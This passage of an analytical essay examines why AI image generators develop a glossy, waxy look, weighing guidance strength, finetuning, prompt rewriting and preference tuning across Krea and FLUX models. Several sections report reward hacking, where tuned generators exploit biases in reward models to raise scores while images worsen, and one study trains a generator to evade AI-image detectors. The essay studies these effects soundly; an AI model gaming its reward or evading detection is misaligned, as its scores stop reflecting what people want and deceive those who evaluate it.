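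Prompt rewriting can't be necessary for the look, since FLUX.1-dev is known for waxy skin and people can run it on their own computers without rewriting their prompts. Researchers could test how much rewriting contributes elsewhere with Krea 2 RAW, an undistilled model that Krea released for research and further training. They could give it the same requests in original and rewritten form, each with weak and strong guidance, and measure saturation, blur and skin texture. Companies that sell access to closed generators could run the same test on their own products.

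### Which parts of the look this explains

Guidance explains saturation and contrast best. It may also contribute to tidy composition. Sadat and colleagues cite earlier findings that strong guidance simplifies a picture's composition. The evidence on smooth surfaces is mixed. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, lists loss of fine detail among the possible effects of very strong guidance, but in Sadat and colleagues' example, the image made without guidance also lacked detail.

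Blurred backgrounds and flattering faces are harder to explain by guidance, which exaggerates only what the prompt already changes. The word "portrait" probably makes a blurred background more likely, because portrait photographers often use one, and guidance could strengthen that effect. But the association itself has to come from the training images or from tuning. None of these guidance studies measured blur or attractiveness. A prompt rewriter could produce both more directly by adding "shallow depth of field" or "beautiful" to the prompt.

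Guidance also resembles preference tuning mathematically. The density it nominally targets can be rearranged as

p(x|c) × (p(x|c) / p(x))^(w−1)

This is the formula for the optimum of preference tuning, with log(p(x|c) / p(x)) as the reward and a penalty weight β of 1/(w − 1), which is 0.25 when w is 5. The reward is high when a picture is much more likely with the prompt than without it, so pictures that strongly suggest their prompt score well. An oversaturated beach could therefore come from over-optimizing a score that measures how typical of a beach the picture is, rather than how much people like it.

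Developers who choose the value of w whose images people or reward models like best are still optimizing for preference, even though they are adjusting only one setting. In Jiang and Ma's tests with ordinary guidance, the average ImageReward score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from −0.503 with w at 3 to −0.032 at 11, then fell to −0.330 at 23. Version 2.1 also scored best at 11. A developer who relied on this score would have chosen 11, where both models' images were still slightly less saturated than photographs. The tests covered only six values of w and used only eight sampling steps, but they provide no evidence that ImageReward gives higher scores to the garish colours produced by very strong guidance.

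Preference tuning can also produce some of the same effects as guidance. Krea ran the whole reinforcement learning stage for Krea 2 without guidance, and Lee and colleagues report that unguided images soon became much more like guided ones. This is probably because moderate guidance raises reward scores, so a generator trained on those scores learns to produce similar images without it. They don't specify how the images became similar, and the change may have been mostly in structure and prompt following. If it included colour, turning off guidance in a tuned generator would no longer restore the plainer colours, and turning it on would exaggerate colours that tuning had already strengthened.

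## Where in training the look appears and disappears

Human ratings, training images and sampling settings can all make pictures glossier. To find out which of them did so in a particular generator, researchers would ideally compare versions from different points in its training, but companies usually release only the finished model. Partial evidence from two generators that Krea worked on seems to conflict. FLUX.1 apparently became glossy after pretraining, whereas Krea 2's images had too much colour before its developers finetuned it.

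### Three versions of FLUX.1

FLUX.1-dev, the public model that users associate with waxy skin, has two close relatives: flux-dev-raw, a pretrained model that Black Forest Labs supplied to Krea, and FLUX.1 Krea, which Krea made from it. *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a vendor website's close summary of Krea's July 2025 essay, repeats Krea's description of the raw model. According to Krea, its pictures were far below the standard of the best generators, but it could draw coherent scenes and render text. Its output ranged from raw to beautiful and had no "AI aesthetics". Krea considered many other public models too "baked" to start from because their developers had already tuned them extensively.

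If this description is right, FLUX.1-dev acquired its look somewhere between the raw model and the release. The raw model had already learned from the pretraining images and had guidance built in, so neither polished photographs on the web nor guidance distillation was enough on its own to make gloss the default. FLUX.1 Krea works in the same software as FLUX.1-dev, so the two presumably use the same decoder to turn compressed images into pixels. If so, the decoder can't explain why one produces waxier skin than the other.

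The comparison can't separate the effects of the steps that Black Forest Labs took after pretraining. "Baked" could refer to supervised finetuning on glossy pictures, to preference tuning or to both, and Meta's experience with Emu suggests that finetuning on a few striking photographs can transform a generator's output without any preference tuning. FLUX.1 is therefore good evidence that the look can appear after pretraining, but much weaker evidence that preference tuning caused it.

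Krea may also have understated how glossy the raw model was. If one in ten of its portraits were glossy, someone looking through a batch would probably still call the model varied, but tuning could raise that share to 86%, as in the earlier worked example. People may also see a clumsy picture with smooth skin as clumsy rather than glossy. And Krea had a reason to present its starting point as free of the look, because it was promoting FLUX.1 Krea as a remedy.

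Sources describe that starting point differently. The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* describes the model as based on FLUX.1-dev, which would mean Krea removed the look from a finished generator rather than avoided adding it. But Black Forest Labs says it provided "a specialized and flexible base model" for the project, which fits Krea's account better.

### How Krea tuned the raw model

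Krea began with supervised finetuning on images that its staff had hand-picked to match their aesthetic standards. It added images made by Krea 1, its earlier generator, because they helped keep quality stable across checkpoints. Finetuning improved the model's images considerably, but Krea wanted more reliable results and a more definite style.

Krea then used a variant of preference optimization called TPO, often for several rounds. The annotators knew the current model's strengths and weaknesses, and Krea made sure they compared varied pictures. It wanted their choices to follow a clear artistic direction rather than the general public's taste. Krea found that good post-training needs surprisingly little data, fewer than a million examples, and that the quality of those examples matters most.

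The best-known attempt to avoid the glossy look succeeded even though it relied on repeated rounds of preference tuning, which suggests that training on human choices doesn't inevitably make pictures glossy.

The case against pooled ratings still holds, however. Krea also tried public preference datasets while developing its methods, and found that they led to unexpected behaviour. The company and general approach were the same but the labels differed, so this is close to a controlled comparison. But Krea reports it as a lesson from experience and gives no figures, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

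The plain style might also have come from the finetuning stage. Krea 1 was supposed to avoid the AI look, so a model trained on its pictures would tend to inherit their style, and preference tuning may only have preserved it. This would also explain why training on AI-made images did not make FLUX.1 Krea's output look greasy, although it did have that effect in Meituan's experiments.

### Why a reward model can miss waxy skin

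Krea's essay points to a technical weakness in the tools that many developers use for tuning. Many popular scorers, a group in which it includes the LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, are adapted from CLIP and look at images only 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Generators commonly produce images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. After shrinking, each pixel that the scorer receives stands for about 21 pixels of the original:

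(1,024 / 224)² ≈ 20.9

Pores two or three pixels wide, fine hairs and film grain mostly disappear. The scorer may then barely distinguish a natural cheek from a waxy one, even if the people whose choices trained it saw the difference clearly.

This wouldn't by itself push a generator towards smooth skin, because the scorer would rate the two cheeks the same. But the scorer wouldn't penalize lost texture either. If smooth surfaces are easier to learn, or if the scorer gives higher scores to the soft lighting that tends to come with them, skin could lose its texture while the score kept rising. Waxy skin would then be a side effect that raters didn't choose, unlike a blurred background, which they can still see in a small image.

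Preference optimization of the kind Krea used can avoid this problem, since it trains the generator directly on people's choices between full-size pictures. That may be one reason FLUX.1 Krea kept more texture, although nobody seems to have isolated the effect. A researcher could do so by tuning the same generator with two reward models that differ only in input resolution.

### Choosing between two glossy pictures

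The images that annotators compare also limit what they can teach a generator. If the generator makes a glossy picture with probability g, the chance that a random pair contains one glossy and one plain picture is

2g(1 − g)

When half of a generator's images are glossy (g = 0.5), half the pairs let raters choose between a glossy image and a plain one. At g = 0.95 only 9.5% do, and at g = 0.99 about 2%, or roughly 2,000 out of 100,000 pairs. In the other pairs, raters might reward better hands or a closer match to the prompt, but they couldn't vote for a plainer style.

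This helps explain why Krea started from a varied model and showed annotators varied images. It also suggests why a look is hard to remove once it has become the default. Lee and colleagues began the preference tuning of Krea 2 with a large set of synthetic pairs, and made sure that most pairs included at least one picture from the model they were tuning. The other picture could come from elsewhere, possibly in a style that the model rarely produced.

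Most preference tuning relies on pairs of generated images, according to *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026), which instead uses real images as the preferred examples. In a second stage, its method degrades images to create worse ones for comparison, mainly in visual fidelity and in how well they match the text. The tuned generators performed about as well as ones tuned on conventional preference labels.

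Real images give the generator targets it could not have produced itself. They don't guarantee a plain style, because a developer could choose retouched advertising photographs. But the result is another reason to distinguish the preference-tuning method from the images it rewards.

### How different FLUX.1 Krea looks

FLUX.1 Krea did much better than FLUX.1-dev in Ye and colleagues' comparison of realism. fal, a company that hosts FLUX.1 Krea, also compared the two by training a LoRA (a small add-on that teaches a generator a particular subject or style) for each model on the same portraits. The FLUX.1-dev version's images were "too shiny" and gave the face sharper creases than the original photographs had. The FLUX.1 Krea version preserved the person's identity better and could still invent new clothes and backgrounds.

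The shine evidently survived training on photographs that lacked it, which suggests that it is a fairly stable property of FLUX.1-dev and doesn't depend on how a user words a prompt. The creases show that the skin the model generates isn't always too smooth, so it may be more accurate to say that FLUX.1-dev replaces real texture with its own. However, fal had a commercial interest in the new model, and these were examples rather than a systematic test.

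An independent test, Why Try AI's *Hands-on with Krea 1*, was less favorable. The author gave ten prompts to Krea 1, GPT-4o's image feature, Google's Imagen 4 and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0, and picked the best of four images from each. Krea 1 did best with cars on a wet street at night, where the other models' pictures looked too clean or cinematic, and it made a convincing grainy portrait of an elderly man. But the author thought Seedream's close-up of a watch looked least like AI, and preferred Imagen's candid picture of a father and toddler. Krea 1 also tended to ignore instructions. For example, it left out the thunderstorm that a Japanese print was supposed to show.

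This comparison is limited evidence because one person judged only ten prompts and knew which model made each picture, but it is a useful check on Krea's claims. The difference between a model built to avoid the look and ordinary commercial generators was inconsistent, and the plainer style may have come with somewhat worse prompt following.

### Excess colour in early versions of Krea 2

Lee and colleagues write that high saturation and texture problems were "prevalent in earlier checkpoints" of Krea 2, and that supervised finetuning on images selected for their beauty helped to fix them. This complicates the idea that a base model starts out without the glossy look.

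The usual explanations don't account well for the excess saturation in these Krea checkpoints. Krea had kept AI-made images out of pretraining and filtered only lightly for beauty, and it began preference tuning only after the finetuning that reduced the saturation. If excess saturation always came from optimizing for what people like, these checkpoints should have had little of it.

More mundane causes are possible. Krea used most of its pretraining computation at low resolution, where fine texture is barely visible, so the model had less opportunity to learn it. Krea also filtered out images with extreme textures and noise patterns. Lee and colleagues think even their current models would improve with longer training. Guidance could also explain some of the colour, if the researchers used it when they inspected those checkpoints. And Krea had already applied some human taste before finetuning,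 when it selected sources for the intermediate stage for their quality and range of styles.

The faults that Lee and colleagues describe changed from stage to stage.

| Stage | Fault | Krea's response |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Flat-colour backgrounds and border artifacts | Filters for images that encouraged them |
| Checkpoints before finetuning | High saturation and poor texture | Finetuning on a small hand-picked set |
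| Preference optimization | Unwanted fine detail late in training | A modified training objective |
| Reinforcement learning | Extra fingers, malformed limbs and distorted text | A separate reward for sound structure |
| Training the prompt rewriter | A single safe style | A reward for variety |

Only the last of these faults resembles the convergence on one polished style that critics blame on preference tuning, and it arose in the prompt rewriter. This is a little surprising, because Lee and colleagues call the general aesthetic reward the main driver of the image model's reinforcement learning. Perhaps the in-house labels kept that reward from favouring gloss, or perhaps the image model's styles did narrow somewhat and Krea didn't regard it as a fault.

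The evidence from FLUX.1 and Krea 2 is easier to reconcile if the glossy look combines traits with different origins. Saturated colour can appear early in training, for technical reasons. Lee and colleagues don't say that the early checkpoints had blurred backgrounds, tidy compositions or flattering faces, and "texture issues" could mean roughness as easily as waxiness. A raw model could therefore have garish colours and still lack the uniform polish that people recognize as AI. Later training can correct the colours or make them worse, depending on which pictures the developer chooses. Emu's guidelines were to choose pictures with vibrant colour, while Krea apparently chose less vibrant ones for its finetuning set.

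### Comparing Krea 2 RAW with Turbo

Krea has released two versions of Krea 2, so outsiders can look for these changes by comparing them, although the versions differ in more than tuning. Krea describes RAW as a base model without post-training and recommends it for further training, while Turbo is the version for making pictures.

| | RAW | Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Before post-training | After post-training and distillation |
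| Recommended steps | 52 | 8 |
| Guidance | 3.5 | Off |
| Resolution | Up to 1K | 1K to 2K |

Krea calls RAW malleable and recommends Turbo for "polished" images. Krea (2026) used the same word in May, when it announced Krea 2, to describe the safe, nice pictures it thinks other generators tend to make. The word may just be loosely chosen, but the overlap is what we would expect if post-training made the output more uniform.

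Comparing the two models' pictures directly could easily mislead. A face that is twice as wide in pixels has less detail per pixel, so Turbo's larger images could seem smoother for that reason alone. Turning guidance off doesn't make the models comparable either, because Krea's distillation trains Turbo to imitate guided images. Generating a picture in eight steps might also reduce texture. A fair test would use the same resolution and the same unexpanded prompts for both models, and run RAW with and without guidance. If RAW's colours became normal without guidance, much of the early saturation would come from sampling.

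Even then, the test would measure the combined effect of finetuning, preference optimization, reinforcement learning and distillation. To separate their effects, a researcher could put RAW through each stage in turn and measure saturation, fine detail and background blur after each. RAW is a suitable starting point. Krea's model card refers to training add-ons "on midtrain" and using them on Turbo, which suggests that RAW dates from before supervised finetuning. If so, it may show the colour problems that Lee and colleagues describe.

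According to Krea, LoRA add-ons trained on RAW work well on Turbo, so post-training can't have completely reorganized what the model learned earlier. This fits Dai and colleagues' suggestion that finetuning mostly restricts a generator to pictures it could already make.

### Pairs that differ only in preference tuning

The cleanest before-and-after measurements come from researchers who tuned a public model themselves, because they know that nothing else changed. Chen and colleagues found that DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO made FLUX.1-dev's images less varied, but D²-Align widened the model's range of styles, as did SRPO, the method Tencent used to retune it for greater realism. Preference tuning therefore does not always make images more alike, even for this one model.

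These experiments measured variety, though, not colour or sharpness. FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1 Krea differ in gloss, but they also differ in both their finetuning images and their preference labels. *Position* concludes that generators override explicit instructions in favour of conventionally beautiful pictures, but we can't tell from a finished model's behaviour which training stage produced it.

### What developers changed in later models

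Krea's remedy has changed. In 2025, it argued for an opinionated model, one tuned to a definite taste, and Black Forest Labs also used the word "opinionated" in the title of its announcement. Less than ten months later, Krea wanted Krea 2 to feel "raw, flexible, unopinionated, and unconstrained". The company now puts more emphasis on letting users choose a style than on giving them a better default.

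Much of that control comes from a separate system that takes its style from the user's reference images. Users can combine several references, adjust their strength, and choose how much the images in a batch differ. Lee and colleagues trained this system with a self-supervised method and then with preference optimization. Krea evidently still finds preference tuning useful, but no longer expects a single tuned taste to suit everyone. This also partly answers Gwern's objection to narrow styles.

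Black Forest Labs gives more credit to training data than to tuning. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the company's October announcement of a small public model, says that learning from images, video and audio together helps the model generate pictures that "feel grounded in the real world". Video contributes motion and physical dynamics, and audio contributes information about events. Training on video could plausibly reduce gloss, because frames from ordinary footage are less likely to be retouched or carefully composed than stock photographs. But the company doesn't make that argument, and its explanation could apply just as well to believable shadows or poses.

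The release includes a base model for finetuning and a distilled model for speed. If both went through the same tuning, comparing them would show how much smoothness distillation adds. Comparing Krea's two models can't show this.

Companies emphasize the look less in their newest products. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (3 December 2026) promotes speed, precise editing and a rise of 14 places over FLUX 3 Image in third-party Elo rankings. Such rankings usually pool many people's votes, so they can favor the same average taste that Krea blamed for the problem. Krea also markets its latest model, Krea 3, as a fast and cheap editor that changes only what the user asks for.

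The default style matters less in editing, because the user's picture supplies most of the colour and texture, but it can still show up in the result, as the yellow cast did in Freepik's copying test. Krea lists a technical report for Krea 3 that covers data, reinforcement learning and preference optimization, so it still uses preference tuning. Krea has retired FLUX.1 Krea from its own service, but the weights are still available for comparison with FLUX.1-dev.

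## Whether people like images less as reward scores rise

In September 2025, Shen and colleagues at Tencent ran the most direct test of overoptimization. They tuned FLUX.1-dev on one reward model, HPSv2.1, using several methods, and then had people rate the images. If HPSv2.1 scores were a good guide to human judgement, the versions with higher scores should have received better ratings.

### How raters judged the tuned versions of FLUX

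The test used 500 prompts, 125 from each of four categories, only one of which was photographs. Ten trained annotators rated the images, supervised by three experts, and five annotators judged the images for each prompt. They graded every image as excellent, good, pass or fail on realism (including freedom from errors), aesthetics, detail and how well it matched the prompt.

The table gives the share of images rated excellent. ReFL and DRaFT are older tuning methods, and Direct-Align and SRPO are Tencent's own.

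| Version of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

ReFL, DRaFT, DanceGRPO and Direct-Align, which simply maximized the reward score, all raised it but reduced the share of images rated excellent overall. ReFL reached the highest score and got the worst overall rating. DRaFT lowered ratings the least, leaving realism and aesthetics almost unchanged.

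These drops are small in absolute terms. If the percentages count individual ratings, each is out of 2,500, and DanceGRPO's fall from 5.3% to 3.7% is about 40 ratings. Ratings of the same picture aren't independent, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. The comparisons also share one set of untuned images, and if those were unusually good, all four methods would look worse than they are. SRPO's lead is far too large to explain this way.

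Ordinary raters often disagree about images, but Tencent's experts trained the annotators to apply the same criteria. This probably made the ratings more consistent but less representative of the public.

Checking DanceGRPO's images with other popular reward models would not have revealed the problem. Their PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic-predictor results rose along with the HPSv2.1 score, while people's ratings fell. Scores did fall on two other automated measures, from 0.678 to 0.585 on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear, and from 0.463 to 0.414 on Tencent's measure of how much more the images resemble a realistic photo than a computer render. The agreement among the reward models casts doubt on the test used in an early study, *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which looked for overoptimization by checking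 whether a tuned generator also did well on reward models it had not trained on. If the reward models share a bias, a generator can exploit it and still pass this test.

Scores from different reward models sometimes move in opposite directions. In *AdaGRPO* (Bu, Ling and colleagues, 2026), tuning FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 raised its HPSv3 and ImageReward scores but lowered its CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Bu and colleagues say images from existing methods have a "plastic appearance". Their own method reached even higher HPSv2 scores, with what they consider more natural skin. They chose the examples themselves and report no ratings by people, but the result suggests that a higher score doesn't have to mean more plastic skin.

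### Rewarding the difference between two descriptions

SRPO used the same reward model as the methods that made the images worse. HPSv2.1 converts an image and a description into two lists of numbers and measures how well they match. If f(x) is the list for image x and C is the list for the description, the score is proportional to f(x) · C, the sum of the products of matching entries. SRPO scores each image twice, once with a wanted quality such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one. It then rewards the difference:

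reward = f(x) · C₁ − f(x) · C₂ = f(x) · (C₁ − C₂)

SRPO rewards the difference between the two scores, so a change to the image that raises both equally has no effect on the reward. Suppose smoothing the skin in a portrait raises its score by 0.02 whether the description begins with "realistic photo" or "computer render". An ordinary reward would encourage the smoothing, but SRPO would not. If adding pores raises the "realistic photo" score by 0.01 and lowers the "computer render" score by 0.01, the difference grows by 0.02, so SRPO would encourage pores.

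The method can't remove a bias that depends on the added words. If the reward model associated "realistic" with sepia tones, SRPO would encourage sepia. Subtraction also discards useful signals that the two scores share, such as a preference for hands with five fingers. Weighting the two scores unequally can keep some of those signals. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the loss was slight, with the GenEval score falling from 0.678 to 0.665.

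Direct-Align is the control, because it uses Tencent's training method and the same reward model as SRPO, but without the subtraction. It reached 3.9% overall, against SRPO's 29.4%. The same reward model could therefore make FLUX's images worse or much better, depending on how the researchers used it. HPSv2.1 evidently learned something about realism from the human choices it was trained on, even though maximizing its score didn't produce realistic pictures.

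Shen and colleagues steered SRPO towards realism, which could explain its higher realism ratings, but its ratings for aesthetics and overall quality rose about as sharply. They also tried adding realism-related words to FLUX.1-dev's prompts for 200 photographic scenes, and report that SRPO did much better without any such words. These results count against the idea that people simply like the glossy look, at least for trained annotators who were told to value realism and detail.

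Ye and colleagues, working outside Tencent, partly checked these results using GPT-5 as the judge. SRPO's images beat real photographs for realism about three times as often as FLUX.1-dev's did. They agree that SRPO made images more realistic but think it "still lacks in aesthetic quality", which is hard to reconcile with the annotators' ratings.

Shen and colleagues also found that the reward's effect depends on when it is applied during image generation. They tuned FLUX on PickScore using only the noisiest quarter of the denoising steps, only the cleanest quarter, or all of them. For 200 prompts, annotators compared the three results and marked the worst one if any was too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. They marked the version tuned on the cleanest steps much more often. Those steps settle fine texture, so a reward that tolerates or favours smoothness can do the most harm there.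 ReFL and DRaFT both concentrate on these late steps. However, the annotators were asked to mark smoothness and saturation as faults, so their answers show which steps produced the gloss but not whether people disliked it.

### Which colours and textures the rewards favour

Shen and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, write that HPSv2 favours red and PickScore favours purple, and add that ImageReward favours overexposed areas. Neither paper gives measurements. Ye and colleagues cite the paper by Shen and colleagues elsewhere and may have taken the claims from it, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. People also don't usually complain about red or purple casts in AI images.

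The evidence that HPS encourages saturated colour is better, because several teams observed it. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned Janus-Pro, a small generator, on HPS. Its images acquired vivid backgrounds and striking colours, and eventually looked oversaturated and unrealistic. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that when a model was tuned on HPSv2, the images began to collapse at around step 160 and became severely oversaturated, while the reward kept rising. When the same researchers tuned on a different reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style instead. The look that overoptimization produces therefore depends on the reward model, and isn't always glossy.

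A small bias can have a large effect because of how many tuning methods use the scores. They generate a group of images for one prompt, subtract the group's average score from each image's score, and divide by the standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

In a group of two, images scoring 0.30 and 0.40 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do images scoring 0.3500 and 0.3501. Once all of a generator's images score about the same, training pushes just as hard on tiny differences, which may reflect only a slightly redder sky. *Pref-GRPO* replaces each image's score with the share of pairwise comparisons it wins, and reports that this preserved FLUX.1-dev's original style.

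Newer reward models have their own weaknesses. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator tuned on HPSv3 for 500 steps. Given a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added an unrequested person, and the image still scored highly. One example can't show how common this is, but it is consistent with the finding that attractive faces raise HPSv3 scores.

Reward models can also miss serious errors. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which one had visible flaws, such as duplicated limbs, and the other did not. HPS scored the image without visible flaws higher in only 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing. An aesthetic predictor did so in 42%, and ImageReward, the best of the existing models, in 68%.

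Yet tuning on HPS did improve Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark whose criteria include realism and aesthetics. Its realism score rose from 0.355 to 0.452 and its aesthetic score from 0.379 to 0.612. Janus-Pro's images were poor to begin with, so even a crude reward could improve them, while FLUX.1-dev had less to gain from the same kind of reward.

### Do reward models mark down detailed images?

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, offer an explanation for this difference between weak and strong generators. It starts from CLIP, the model from which many reward models are adapted. Ba and colleagues approximate CLIP's score as

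I(v; t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

Here I(t) is the amount of information in the text, I(v) is the amount in the image, and I(v; t) is the amount they share. Improving a poor image mostly adds things that are in the prompt, so the score rises. A good image already contains those things, so further improvements, such as texture and atmosphere, mostly add information that is not in the prompt, and the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top.

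Suppose a prompt contains 100 units of information. A plain image that contains 100 units and shares 80 with the prompt scores 80/√(100 × 100), or 0.8. A richer image that contains 200 units and shares 90 matches the prompt better but scores 90/√(100 × 200), or about 0.64.

Ba and colleagues had a language model write more elaborate versions of 360,000 prompts and generated images from them. They compared these richer images with ones that people had preferred for the original prompts. CLIP scored the richer image higher in 52.8% of test pairs, ImageReward in 58.0%, HPSv2 in 71.6%, and PickScore in 75.4%.

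HPSv2 and PickScore, two of the most widely used preference models, usually gave the more detailed image a higher score. Ba and colleagues count the remaining pairs as mistakes, but they assumed that the more detailed images were better without asking people, some of whom may well have preferred the simpler ones. In a closer comparison, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo made images from both the simple and the elaborate prompts. The elaborate prompts lowered the average CLIP score from 0.340 to 0.326, but the HPS score only from 0.277 to 0.276. The evidence that reward models penalize detail is therefore good for CLIP but weak for HPSv2 and PickScore.

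Ba and colleagues also trained new reward models that don't penalize extra detail, and tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on them. Ten annotators compared the images for 300 prompts. The version tuned on a model that scores only the image beat the untuned generator 70.9% of the time and a version tuned on PickScore 61.7% of the time. A second version, whose reward also depended on the prompt, beat the untuned generator 67.3% of the time and the PickScore version 71.4% of the time.

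The study didn't compare the PickScore version with the untuned generator, so it didn't directly test whether tuning on PickScore made the images worse. The Bradley–Terry formula allows a rough estimate, but the first pair of results implies that the PickScore version would beat the untuned generator 60% of the time, and the second pair implies 45%. The study's evidence that a different reward can produce images people like more is therefore stronger than its evidence that tuning on PickScore did harm.

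### What happened when ByteDance added a second reward

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, report in *DanceGRPO* that models tuned with their method on the HPSv2.1 reward alone tended to produce unnatural, "oily" images. As they tuned FLUX, its images grew brighter and more detailed. Adding CLIP as a second reward made the images look more natural but resulted in a lower HPSv2.1 score.

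| Version of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 score | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

Tuning on HPSv2.1 alone also made the generator worse at drawing the right objects, while tuning on both rewards made it better at this than the untuned version. So the company that published the method knew that the version with the highest preference score didn't make the best pictures, and it accepted a lower score to get better ones.

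Shen and colleagues write that CLIP is biased towards underexposed images, which would offset the saturation that HPSv2.1 encourages, so CLIP may have helped partly by accident. They regard this as a compromise between two biases, not a solution. If they are right, adding CLIP could correct a picture's brightness without restoring skin texture.

Xue and colleagues also asked artists to compare images for 240 prompts of their own before and after tuning, and the artists consistently preferred FLUX's tuned images. In Tencent's test, DanceGRPO lowered the ratings, but the two tests probably used different rewards. Tencent tuned on HPSv2.1 alone, whereas ByteDance's main FLUX model used both rewards, though the paper doesn't specify which version the artists saw. Each team was also evaluating its own method and found that it worked.

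Tencent's version of DanceGRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score by only 0.008, compared with 0.068 in ByteDance's own experiment. Either the ratings began to fall after a very small rise in the score, or Tencent's version didn't work as well as the original, in which case the comparison would make SRPO look better than it is.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't seem to solve the problem. Xue and colleagues left it out because it made little difference. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) compared tuning with and without the penalty and found similar faults whenever the two runs reached similar rewards. The penalty mainly delayed the faults. Stopping training early avoids the collapse but doesn't remove its cause, according to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026). Changing the reward looks more promising, since Chen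 and colleagues preserved FLUX's variety that way with D²-Align.

### Tuning on five million votes

Tencent's table compares the end results of different methods. Following one generator through training is a stricter test of overoptimization. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this with FLUX.2-dev, a successor to FLUX.1-dev, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Most of them work at Arena, a company that ranks AI models by public vote. They trained a new reward model on about five million of Arena's votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, and compared the generator with its untuned version every 30 training steps.

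Tuning on the preference reward alone kept raising the reward, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell. Tuning on PickScore gave the same pattern. Even at its best point, the version tuned on Arena's reward won only 50.7% of comparisons with the untuned model, and the PickScore version won 46.1%. For another generator, Ideogram 4, the figures were lower, at 26.6% and 33.4%.

This is the typical pattern of overoptimization, except that an AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged the images rather than people. A second AI judge, GPT-5.4, gave the two FLUX.2 versions 41.7% and 51.7%, reversing their order. The judges also considered the prompt, and Ban and colleagues think the preference reward fails mainly because it overlooks missing objects and other departures from the request. An image could therefore have lost these comparisons without looking worse.

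Ban and colleagues then added rewards for including everything the prompt asked for and for leaving out unwanted additions. They also found that the tuned model raised its score by adding garbled text and by turning illustrations into cinematic photographs. The final recipe averaged two models, one trained without a defence against these behaviours and one trained with the preference reward withheld when an AI judge detected them.

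Ban and colleagues tested this version in blind public votes on Arena. Tuning raised FLUX.2-dev's rating from 1,133 to 1,202, a lead that normally means winning about 60% of comparisons against the original. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points from a simpler version of the recipe, not much more than the margin of error. They didn't put the versions tuned on preference alone to a public vote, so the human evidence covers only tuning that worked.

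The same experiment suggests that part of the problem is a shortage of data. With the other rewards in place, the tuned FLUX.2-dev won 53.7% of comparisons when the preference model was trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set. This fits the idea that reward models trained on few votes often mispredict what people choose. The votes used to train the reward and those used to test the result came from the same website, so the experiment doesn't show that Arena's voters want what other users want.

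### Realistic images that still score well

If preference models required gloss, they should give realistic photographs low scores. Ye and colleagues tested something close to this with RealGen, a version of FLUX.1-dev that they tuned without a preference reward. They rewarded it for evading two detectors of AI-made images and for matching the prompt. They also trained a language model to rewrite prompts for the same purpose, and it learned to add requests for flaws and phrases such as "shot on iPhone".

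| Generator | Beat real photographs | HPSv2.1 score | HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.6% | 0.312 | 13.58 |
| SRPO | 40.7% | 0.297 | 12.43 |
| RealGen | 43.4% | 0.319 | 13.61 |
| RealGen with prompt rewriting | 50.2% | 0.282 | 11.11 |

Without prompt rewriting, GPT-5 judged RealGen's images far more realistic than FLUX.1-dev's, and their preference scores were slightly higher, so high scores don't require gloss. With rewriting, the images were about as convincing as real photographs, but their scores fell well below FLUX.1-dev's. The deliberate imperfections may have lowered the scores, which would fit the snapshot argument. But the rewritten prompts may also have changed what the pictures showed, so the drop isn't necessarily a penalty for realism.

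A generator rewarded for fooling detectors might learn to hide traces that people can't see. Ye and colleagues checked for this with a third detector that wasn't used in training. Its estimate of the probability that an image was real rose from 14.9% for FLUX.1-dev to 31.7% for RealGen, so the improvement wasn't limited to the detectors used as rewards.

Their results for preference tuning are harder to reconcile with Tencent's. Tuning FLUX.1-dev on PickScore raised the share of comparisons it won against real photographs from 12.6% to 23.0%, and tuning on HPSv2.1 raised it to 19.1%. Tencent's annotators mostly saw realism decline after tuning on HPSv2.1. Ye and colleagues also describe their tuned images as cartoonish or artistic, with "oily" portraits, which doesn't sound like an improvement. GPT-5 may have responded to something other than skin, such as better lighting or fewer errors.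 Without human ratings of the same images, it isn't clear which result to trust, so Tencent's finding isn't settled.

### Why the results don't explain FLUX's original look

Tencent, ByteDance, Ye's team, and Chen and colleagues all started with FLUX.1-dev, which already gave people waxy skin in its images, so their experiments can't show how the model came to do that.

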